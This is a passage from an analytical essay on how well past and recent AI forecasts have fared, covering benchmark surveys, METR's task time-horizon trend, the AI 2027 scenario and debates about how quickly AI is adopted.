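The best reason to take the old failures seriously is that they have a common cause. Each forecaster saw a machine do something impressive and underestimated what remained. Some early researchers thought a program that mastered chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. Hinton had seen deep learning succeed at recognising images, and Musk had cars that could handle much ordinary driving. A 1982 article in *Fortune*, which Muehlhauser quotes, called this mistake the "first-step fallacy". Tadepalli similarly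 questions the 2027 forecast's step from excellent AI researchers to AI that excels at nearly everything. Expertise did not prevent the mistake, since Simon and Hinton knew as much about their subjects as anyone alive.

But few of these failures were independent of each other. Simon, Minsky and McCarthy belonged to the same small community, and Minsky said in 1961 that he believed Simon shared his optimism. Their forecasts may amount to a single mistake made together. Musk's long series of forecasts was about one company's product, which he also had an interest in selling.

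The early forecasters also had no measured trend in AI's abilities. Simon cited the speed of research but gave no measure of it, and he warned that successful programs were "still very few". Today's forecasters have years of test results, although a trend only partly answers the first-step fallacy. Cotra's model showed how badly progress on one task can mislead a forecaster about another.

Selection makes past forecasting look worse than it was, because people who expect nothing dramatic have little reason to publish a date. *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, a reply published in the same journal as Simon's speech, includes the joke that would-be prophets should "never make negative predictions". *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion of AI forecasting, reports that surveys of similar people gave dates up to 23 years later than public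 statements did. Modern collections can have the same problem. AI Forecast Ledger deliberately tracks the "loudest" predictions, and only one of the five it has settled came true.

Finally, forecasts can fail repeatedly even when a technology is close, so past failures don't show that it is still far away. Simon expected a computer chess champion by 1967, and Darrach wrote in 1970 that a chess program would probably "master the masters" in four or five years. Both were wrong, which showed that people were bad at judging the date. But anyone who concluded in 1996 that the next such forecast must also be wrong would have been mistaken, because Deep Blue's victory came in 1997.

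As a rough calculation, suppose a reader gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, based on other evidence, and now hears leading experts say that it is near. Assume the experts would certainly say so if it were true. How much their claim should raise the reader's estimate then depends on how often experts have said the same when AGI was not near. The table divides the years from 1957 to 2016 into six decades and applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability.

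| Decades with false alarms | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 40% |
| 2 of 6 | 25% |
| 6 of 6 | 10% |

The second row fits Muehlhauser's history best, since the peak of hype lasted a little under two decades. On that count, expert confidence is some evidence, but much weaker evidence than it would be without any past false alarms. The result is inexact because it depends on which claims count as false alarms and on an assumed starting point of 10%.

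The earlier failures therefore justify lowering high probabilities more than low ones. If a forecaster says that AGI is 80% likely within ten years and offers little except expert judgement, it would be reasonable to lower that to below 50%. A forecaster who says 20% has already allowed for a large chance that AGI won't arrive in that time, so the earlier failures give little reason to go lower. Where a forecast relies on measurements, it makes sense to examine those directly and discount only the parts that rest on judgement.

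## How have recent AI forecasts of one to five years turned out?

Many AI forecasts made since 2021 include a number and a date, which makes them easier to grade than the old claims about thinking machines. For one of the largest collections, the AI Digest asked 421 people around the start of 2025 to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results.

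| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: tasks from professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
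| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted most of the test scores well, and were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and RE-Bench. Their largest error on a test score was for Cybench, which they underestimated by 20 points. Some of those who explained their answers had judged the test to be hard without looking at how fast scores were rising. Others thought AI companies would be reluctant to report that their models were good at hacking.

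The forecasters did worse on what happened outside the tests. Revenue was nearly double their forecast. The survey's outdated starting figure explains part of the error, but many forecasters also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to at most about $19 billion from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion, but it grew almost fivefold. Public concern about technology reached only about a third of the level they expected.

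The AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI's risk ratings for its own models would rise. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and all three ratings rose. The average Brier score of these forecasts is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering "50%" every time, but three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' skill.

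The respondents were unusually bullish about AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. That half forecast the year's results about as well as the respondents who expected such machines later. Epoch AI explains that two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about how much those scores have to do with human-level AI.

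### Forecasts for 2026

Most forecasts that reached into 2026 underestimated how fast AI would progress. In August 2025 Benjamin Todd joined LEAP, a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public who forecast AI progress. The table shows several forecasts that Todd scored in October 2026.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
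| LiveCodeBench Pro (a programming test), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI assistance, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

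Todd's forecasts on the first two questions were higher than most of the panel's, but still far too low. Better forecasts were possible at the time. The AI Digest's respondents had already correctly forecast a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025. Todd's forecast was lower, though he made it months later and for a date a year further off.

Todd gives two reasons for the error. First, AI had been improving faster since 2024, but in early 2025 nobody could tell whether this would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. Second, Todd misjudged low scores by treating a two-point rise as the same amount of progress from 2% as from 10%. If a score doubles at regular intervals, it takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%.

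Three of Todd's forecasts fell within their ranges, and the two that missed were much too slow. Revenue may be an exception to the general pattern, because Todd's median of $225 billion for leading AI companies at the end of 2026 could prove too high. Todd correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now.

Among the groups Todd compared, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Progress they expected in six months typically took six to eighteen months.

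The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

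Cases like this can make forecasters look more pessimistic than they are. By 2026, a forecast of 2054 can only have been proven wrong if the achievement came early. If researchers expect another achievement in 2054 and it doesn't come until 2080, their error won't be visible for decades. Forecasts for a fixed date such as the end of 2025 don't have this problem, because they can miss in either direction.

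Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 model put transformative AI in the 2050s, has been one of the better short-range forecasters. She came third in the AI Digest's survey for 2025. In January 2026 she made ten predictions for the year in five areas. In each area she chose one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She scored them in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models:

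- **Games:** a model had finished a Pokémon game, but none matched a top player at the more difficult *Slay the Spire 2*.
- **Mathematics:** several systems had solved the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI had also found proofs worthy of a top journal, though it might not have been able to write the papers.
- **Game design:** a model could probably make a cheap visual novel, but not a very good game.
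- **Video:** a coherent four-minute film seemed likely by the end of the year.
- **Logistics:** it was unclear whether a model could organise a child's birthday party, and a wedding was far out of reach.

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. But her probabilities implied that about five of the ten would be reached by the end of December, and roughly four had been reached by mid-August, including the doubtful cases. That is quite good calibration so far, especially as she deliberately included hard tasks. She notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

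### Did METR's trend predict 2026?

METR's task time horizon is the trend that people cite most often when they argue for short timelines. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, explain how METR calculates it:

1. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, and the researchers record how long the successful attempts take. The first set had 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from one-second decisions to projects of up to thirty hours.
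2. AI models attempt the same tasks, about eight times each.
3. The researchers fit a curve to each model's results to show how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the formula *p* = *σ*(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)), where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, also measured in human working time, and *β* is how steeply success falls with task length. The function *σ* turns any number into a probability and turns zero into 50%, so a model has an even chance on a task as long as its horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that models could complete tasks about a fifth as long as their horizon 80% of the time. A model with a one-hour horizon would therefore complete about 80% of twelve-minute tasks and, since the curve is symmetrical on a log scale,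 about 20% of five-hour tasks.

The best model of 2019 had a horizon of two seconds. Over the next six years the horizon doubled about every seven months, reaching about an hour by March 2025. Another twenty months at that rate would bring it to about seven hours in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

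After less than two years, the seven-month trend was therefore too low by a factor of almost four. It would have reached 27 hours in December 2027, thirteen months late. The result depends on which of METR's published rates we use. The table extends each rate to November 2026 from the best model METR had measured when it published that rate.

| Published | Models used | Doubling time | Starting horizon | Horizon in November 2026 |
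|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Since 2019 | 7 months | 1 hour, March 2025 | 7 hours |
| 2025 | 2024 only | 143 days | 1 hour, March 2025 | 19 hours |
| January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days | 5.3 hours, November 2025 | 19 hours |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 5.3 hours, November 2025 | 36 hours |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 5.3 hours, November 2025 | 90 hours |

People sometimes remember the trend as a better forecast than it was. METR's main estimate in 2025 was a doubling every seven months, and Kwa and colleagues mentioned faster growth since 2024 only as a possibility. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) instead describes the original plot as showing a doubling every four months, which would have given 32 hours, close to the reported figure.

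Farmer and Lafond found that longer records gave better forecasts of technology costs. For AI in 2025, the longer record gave a worse forecast because the rate of progress had changed. But the shortest record isn't always the best. In January 2026, extending the rate since 2024 gave a forecast of 90 hours by November, more than three times what METR reported. Forecasters therefore still have to judge which part of a trend to extend.

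Some people expected even faster growth. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt recalls finding the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 fairly convincing. On that view, models might have had an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours.

These comparisons are rough because METR has changed its tasks twice. In January 2026, it expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, which helped shorten the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, even though the models were mostly the same. In November, it added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The 27-hour figure comes from the new, harder tasks whose answers can be checked, so it can't simply be added to the earlier trend. The same models might have scored higher on the old tasks.

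In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% chance of a figure between about 15 and 40. In February, METR estimated that a new model had already reached about 12 hours. By early March she had decided that her forecast was much too low, and in a post on Planned Obsolescence (2026) she guessed more than 100 hours instead. Judged by METR's November figure, her original forecast looks very good and the correction looks like an overreaction. But her new guess was about tasks similar to the old ones, and she had warned that METR might be unable to measure horizons that long, so we may never find out which forecast was better.

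The February estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% range from 5 to 66 hours. The old set had few long tasks, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 that would take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much such problems matter. Plausible errors in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all the models equally shifts the whole trend line without making it steeper, so the growth rate is more trustworthy than the figure for any one model.

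Doublings of the time horizon don't all represent the same amount of progress, according to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For AI models, tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes, but above half an hour the difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may explain some of the fast growth after 2023, when the best models had horizons of a few minutes, but it can't explain the growth since March 2025, all of which happened in the harder range.

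The most serious objection is that the tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data that OpenAI and Google had released on how AI performed on their own work. Naam calculated from general test results that the best models in September should have completed 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. In the companies' data, the figure was about twelve minutes at OpenAI (133 times lower) and nine minutes at Google (177 times lower).

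Part of this gap probably comes from Naam's calculation. Its figure of 26.7 hours in September seems too high, because Todd, writing in October, thought models were on track for about six hours at 80% success by the end of the year. Another part may come from whose working time is used to measure a task. When Kwa and colleagues tested models on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times. If OpenAI and Google measured tasks by how long their own experts need, their figures would be much lower for that reason alone. But the contractors' slower pace would not explain the whole gap, since six hours is thirty times as long as twelve minutes. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, as Naam discusses, which would keep success rates low however good the models were.

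METR's trend is therefore a forecast of performance on well-defined tasks, and models have improved at those faster than it predicted. METR's latest results suggest that models are weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

### Two stories about the near future

Besides extrapolating numerical trends, some forecasters have tried to describe whole years in advance. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, published the essay *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Collier (2026) went through the essay with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

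| Kokotajlo's forecast in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 2023, training a leading model costs over $100 million and revenue covers it | Right |
| By 2024, the US and China are fighting over computer chips | Right, but it began in 2022 |
| By 2024, the chip shortage eases as new factories open | Wrong: the factories were late and the shortage got worse |
| In 2024–2026, AI propaganda spreads and political groups split into separate internets | Mostly wrong |
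| In 2025, companies make models work longer instead of making them bigger, and AI agents appear | Right |
| Companies build these agents by training language models on games such as *Diplomacy* | Wrong: they used coding, mathematics and web research |
| In 2026, hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots | Too low |
| By 2026, AI has not raised economic growth | Right, according to Kokotajlo |

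This is an impressive record at horizons of two to five years, and it came from a narrative forecast, a type that did worse than trend-based forecasts in Mullins's data. But Kokotajlo also used trends, estimating the size of future models partly by extending Cotra's figures. Otherwise, he asked what the obvious next use of the technology would be. He says he was somewhat lucky to get the exact years right.

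The grading was informal, and Kokotajlo took part in it. He says his forecasts about chip factories were too vague to judge properly. There is also a selection problem, because people went back to this essay after seeing how much of it had come true, and we don't know how many similar essays from 2021 have been forgotten. Kokotajlo was better at predicting what companies would build than at predicting factories or politics, which fits Wise's finding about technology and its effects.

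*AI 2027* had a shorter horizon and made more numerical predictions. Its early predictions were ahead of actual progress. A commenter in tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) pointed out in August 2025 that the scenario had models scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that month, when the best score was about 75%. The best score was still only 81% at the end of the year. Another commenter noted that the scenario had models completing four-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of 2025. Models actually reached three hours in April 2026.

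A February 2026 self-assessment of the scenario estimated that AI was moving at about 65% of the speed it had described. At that speed, an event forecast for two years after publication would take about three. Todd's more recent estimate is 70–90%. Revenue exceeded the scenario's forecast, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

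The scenario in *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up AI research. This is its most important forecast and the hardest to grade. In February the authors gave it a score of 17%. They explained in comments on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in April 2025. They still thought the rate of increase they had forecast was about right. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded that the acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario, because METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at twice its historical rate.

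Progress was thus judged far behind the forecast and then, nine months later, well ahead of it. AI may really have begun to help much more, but nobody can observe this directly, so the two sides may not agree on the result as they could for revenue or a test score. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If it were 1.3, the scenario would look too fast again.

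### Why do other reviews find too much optimism?

Jessica Taylor, who writes on LessWrong as jessicata, reviews AI predictions every year. Of the eleven predictions about 2025 she graded, eight overestimated progress. One person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Another predicted that the AI agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.

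Taylor and Todd reached opposite conclusions mainly because they looked at different people. Taylor collected striking statements about the near future, and she notes that people who make them are more likely to expect impressive progress. The AI Digest and LEAP asked all their respondents the same questions, including people who expected very little progress. These surveys are better evidence about forecasters in general than Taylor's list, which is better evidence about the predictions that attract attention.

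Several of the failed predictions on her list were wrong mainly about timing. OpenAI published its solution to a Millennium Prize problem about eight months after the deadline. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that ends with predictions for the next twelve months, has also made predictions that came true late. For example, it predicted in 2023 that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model. This happened, but only after the twelve months had passed.

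Of the 69 predictions that the State of AI Report has graded since it began in 2018, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. In the latest round, only two of ten were fully right. The 48% success rate doesn't show whether the report forecasts well, because it gives no probabilities and deliberately predicts unusual events. It also grades its own predictions. The differences between subjects are more informative. With half credit for partly right answers, the report's predictions scored 75% on what companies would do and 63% on research, but only 38% on investment and on international politics.

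The other reviews show a similar split. Forecasters usually came close on test scores for the following year, and when they missed at longer range, they mostly guessed too low. They also underestimated revenue. But those who expected propaganda, mass replacement of workers or public alarm within a year or two mostly overestimated these effects. Test scores depend mainly on what AI companies do, and the companies were working hard to raise them, while social effects also depend on customers, voters and governments, who can react slowly or unexpectedly.

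Accuracy also depended on when a forecast was made. Forecasts from early 2025 that extended the old trend underestimated progress, which had sped up in 2024. Anyone who expected a further jump in 2025, a possibility Greenblatt had considered, overestimated it. By 2026 the faster trend was clear, and Todd's later forecasts improved.

### From two years to ten

The recent record weakens the claim that AI experts and companies always promise too much. People who expected fast progress on tests were generally closer to the truth than people who expected little. But most of the many underestimates since 2025 have the same cause, the faster progress that began around 2024 and continued. They are therefore not independent, and a record of one or two years is close to a single observation of whether that trend continued. If the faster progress had stopped in 2025, the same forecasters would have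 made many overestimates instead.

A wrong growth rate also has more time to compound in a ten-year forecast, as it did in Cotra's 2020 model. Doubling every four months instead of every seven would make METR's horizon more than 7,000 times as long after ten years. Forecasters who look one year ahead can correct their rate every year, as Cotra and Todd did, but a ten-year forecaster has to choose a rate now and guess whether it will change.

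Of these forecasts, only Kokotajlo's essay looked as far as five years ahead and has reached its end date, but it described a world in which AI had not yet changed the economy much. Forecasters have not yet had a chance to show that they can predict the kind of change transformative AI would bring.

The superforecasters' longer-range views are also still untested. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hadshar (2023) reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed. The five AI specialists who answered gave 9%.

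Those forecasts won't resolve for another four years, but superforecasters have been among the groups that predicted the slowest progress on AI questions that have already resolved. If they underestimated progress on tests because they doubted that fast trends would last, the same doubt probably lowered their estimate for AGI, and 1% was too low. How much higher it should have been depends on how closely AGI is connected to what the tests measure.

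## Can a benchmark trend tell us when AI will be transformative?

A trend forecasts a score, while a short timeline claim forecasts an event. Even if we knew exactly how METR's task time horizon would grow over the next five years, we would still have to work out what that growth meant for the world. This involves three questions:

1. How high a score would be enough?
2. Can a model with that score do real work of the same length?
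3. How long would people take to put such a model to use, and how long would the effects take to spread?

### How high a score would be enough?

Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November 2026 that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Growing from their figure of 27 hours to a horizon of *H* hours takes log₂(*H*/27) doublings. The table shows how long this would take for three possible thresholds, at the recent rate and at the older rate of one doubling every seven months.

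| Threshold | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months (August 2027) | 18 months (May 2028) |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months (September 2028) | 43 months (June 2030) |
| A hundred work-years (200,000 hours) | 12.9 | 46 months (September 2030) | 90 months (May 2034) |

The older rate is still worth considering because the recent one is uncertain. METR estimated a time horizon of 5.3 hours for the best model of November 2025. Comparing that with the figure of 27 hours a year later gives a doubling every five months, but METR measured the two on different tasks.

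The highest threshold is 1,200 times the lowest, but the trend reaches it only three years later at the recent rate and six years later at the older one. A thousandfold error or disagreement about what AI must be able to do amounts to about ten doublings, so it shifts the expected date by years rather than decades.

Forecasters sometimes change their minds about the threshold. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. He lowered the time horizon he thought this would require from three years to one. On a steady trend, that change moves the date 1.6 doublings earlier, or six to eleven months. His median moved by about a year and a half, from late 2029 to mid-2028, so other changes to the forecast probably mattered more.

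The calculation assumes that the trend holds. A small but persistent change of pace can matter as much as a huge mistake about the threshold. In the next table, the first doubling takes 3.6 months, and each later one is 10% quicker or slower than the one before.

| Threshold | Each doubling 10% quicker | Steady | Each doubling 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 9 months | 9 months | 10 months |
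| One work-year | 17 months | 22 months | 29 months |
| A hundred work-years | 27 months | 46 months | 87 months |

The change of pace hardly moves the date for a time horizon of one work-month, because so few doublings remain, but it moves the date for a hundred work-years by five years. If each doubling were 10% quicker than the last, even infinitely many doublings would take only 36 months, and the time horizon would become infinite by November 2029.

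There is a serious argument that the growth of time horizons will speed up. An AI that could do everything people can do might not fail at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. To reach infinity, the trend would have to speed up at some point. Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original study, accepts this argument in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a note for METR (2026), but says there is little data on how sharply growth will speed up. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing this parameter alone can move the arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

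Growth could also slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, argued that the fast pace came from companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. It predicted that growth would return to the older rate in 2026 or 2027, because companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly once it took up a sizeable share of their computing power. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet.

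The calculation also assumes that reaching some time horizon is enough to make AI transformative. Kwa calls speculation about time horizons of months or years "fraught". All of METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. Kwa says there is no right answer to whether a model with a three-year horizon would need as much feedback from a manager as a person does or none at all, because METR had no tasks in which a model works back and forth with a person.

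The AI Futures Project faced the same problem. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that it is unclear which time horizon would mean that coding had been automated, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, which is closer to the event they want to forecast.

A threshold can also be set too high. The same post that predicted a slowdown guessed that a horizon of about six months, or 1,000 working hours, would probably be enough to double the speed of research inside AI companies. METR estimated that Anthropic was already progressing at nearly twice its earlier rate when public models had reached a horizon of only 27 hours. If METR is right and AI caused most of the increase, a horizon far below six months was enough.

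### Does a high score mean useful work?

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises how often people share METR's chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. One reason for doubt is that people still do many short tasks themselves, even when models have long time horizons. When the best models had a horizon of about an hour, Epoch AI asked in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* why people still wrote their own emails, most of which take far less than an hour.

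Time horizons vary greatly between fields. According to Kwa, they are about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at its screen. Kwa estimated that a 2025 model had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

Reliability also matters. METR usually measures horizons at 50% reliability, but some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are damaging or hard to spot. METR can't measure horizons at 99% reliability. Kwa estimates that doing so would require about 300 very different tasks of each length, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves.

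Tests also miss some of what makes work useful. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* examined code that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests were not good enough for the software's maintainers to accept.

OpenAI has published some of the best evidence on this gap. In September 2026, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The view inside OpenAI*, the company announced that it had built an automated "research intern". It can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, examined how coding agents did on the tasks that staff actually gave them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026)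 gives the estimated share that they finished without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

An agent that can complete some tasks lasting days still fails at more than half of those lasting two to four hours. Success rates also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

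But the agents were improving quickly. In October they did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. Fitting METR's curve to these four figures gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, which is a doubling every five months. At that rate, the horizon on OpenAI's own work would reach a work-month in spring 2029 and a work-year around the end of 2030. Both dates are about two years later than those from the fast trend on METR's tasks.

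This is only a rough estimate, because four numbers can't establish a trend, and staff may have given the agents harder work as the agents improved. Naam reads the company's data less favorably. At 80% success, OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. Naam's figure for the gap between benchmark-based and internal horizons depends on which models are compared. With the same models on both sides, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's, much less than the ratios of 133 and 177 that Naam found for the best models of September.

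If such a gap stayed constant, it would only delay the date. A factor of 41 is 5.4 doublings, which take 19 months at the recent rate and a little over three years at the older one. If the gap keeps growing, the benchmark trend is the wrong one to extend. There is some reason to expect it to grow, because Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can therefore train models by reinforcement learning.

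*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests a wider range of work. It uses real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, in fields such as architecture, video and game design. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

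This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has improved only at tidy tests, since few of these projects have answers that a computer can check, and many took the professionals more than a day. They are still easier to hand over than most jobs. A freelance project comes with a written brief and ends when the client accepts it, while an employee has to work out what needs doing, remember what happened last month and deal with colleagues. A client would also have to check the results to find the 41% that were good.

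Models seem to be improving even at work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR rates the tests designed by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish. A forecaster who thinks AGI depends mainly on judgement therefore has no good trend to extend.

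### How long do use and effects take to spread?

Even if AI can do a job, people still have to adopt it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this will take decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products, which each happen at their own pace. Adoption is limited by how quickly people, organisations and laws can change. Electric motors, for example, did little for productivity until owners had rebuilt their factories around them, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity as a normal technology, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant.

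The figures for 2026 show adoption at very different depths:

- About a quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau data in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.
- Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily.
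- In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies said that AI had affected their operating profit at all, little changed from the year before.

The profit figure gives the strongest support to Narayanan and Kapoor. Models became far more capable over the year, but the share of companies that reported an effect on their profits did not grow. However, the survey counts companies, so it would not show much larger gains at those already benefiting. The rapid growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue shows that some customers were finding a lot of use for AI.

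*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by the AI Futures Project and Scott Alexander, argues that AI was already spreading faster than earlier technologies, partly because many workers started using it without waiting for their employers. It also argues that slow adoption elsewhere would not stop AI from speeding up AI research, because a company that builds a better AI researcher can use it immediately, without waiting for hospitals to adopt it or laws to change.

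The two sides later agreed, in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that AI would remain a normal technology until someone developed a strong form of AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. Past adoption is therefore good evidence about tools that help workers, but much weaker evidence about AI that could replace them. Companies had to rebuild their factories to make good use of electric motors, but an AI that could do everything a remote employee does might fit into a company much as a new employee would.

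Today's adoption figures are almost no help in predicting whether a superhuman AI researcher will exist in 2027, but they matter a lot for claims about transformative AI, which is defined by its effects. Suppose that AGI arrives in 2030 and the economy takes fifteen years to reorganise around it. A forecast of AGI by 2032 would be right, but a forecast of transformative AI by 2036 would be wrong. If a benchmark trend stays steady, a thousandfold mistake about the threshold shifts the forecast date by three to six years. Whether AI spreads as quickly as a new app or as slowly as the electric motor could shift the date of transformative AI by thirty years.

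### Near in date but far in content

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. They reason that the number of human researchers grows by a few per cent a year, while the amount of thinking that AI systems can do is growing hundreds of times faster. This has only a modest effect on total research effort today because AI's share is small. Once AI does as much research as people do, however, they expect the total to grow at a rate closer to AI's, and new technology to follow.

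To illustrate this, they imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years. The first test of an atomic bomb would then come about eight months after the discovery of nuclear fission. The people in governments and other institutions would not think ten times faster to keep up.

The strongest objection to calling short timeline claims near-range is that if the next five years bring a century's worth of change, someone describing 2031 today is in much the same position as someone in 1926 describing 2026. If we judge a forecast's range by the amount of change it covers, this is a longer-range forecast than Kahn and Wiener's, which covered only a third of a century. The track record of old long-range forecasts would then apply to short timeline claims too, probably even more strongly.

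The objection holds for descriptions of the world after such a change, but less clearly for forecasts of when the change will begin. Kahn and Wiener had to account for 33 years of other people's inventions and choices. Someone who forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 has to account only for what happens before it arrives, however much happens afterwards.

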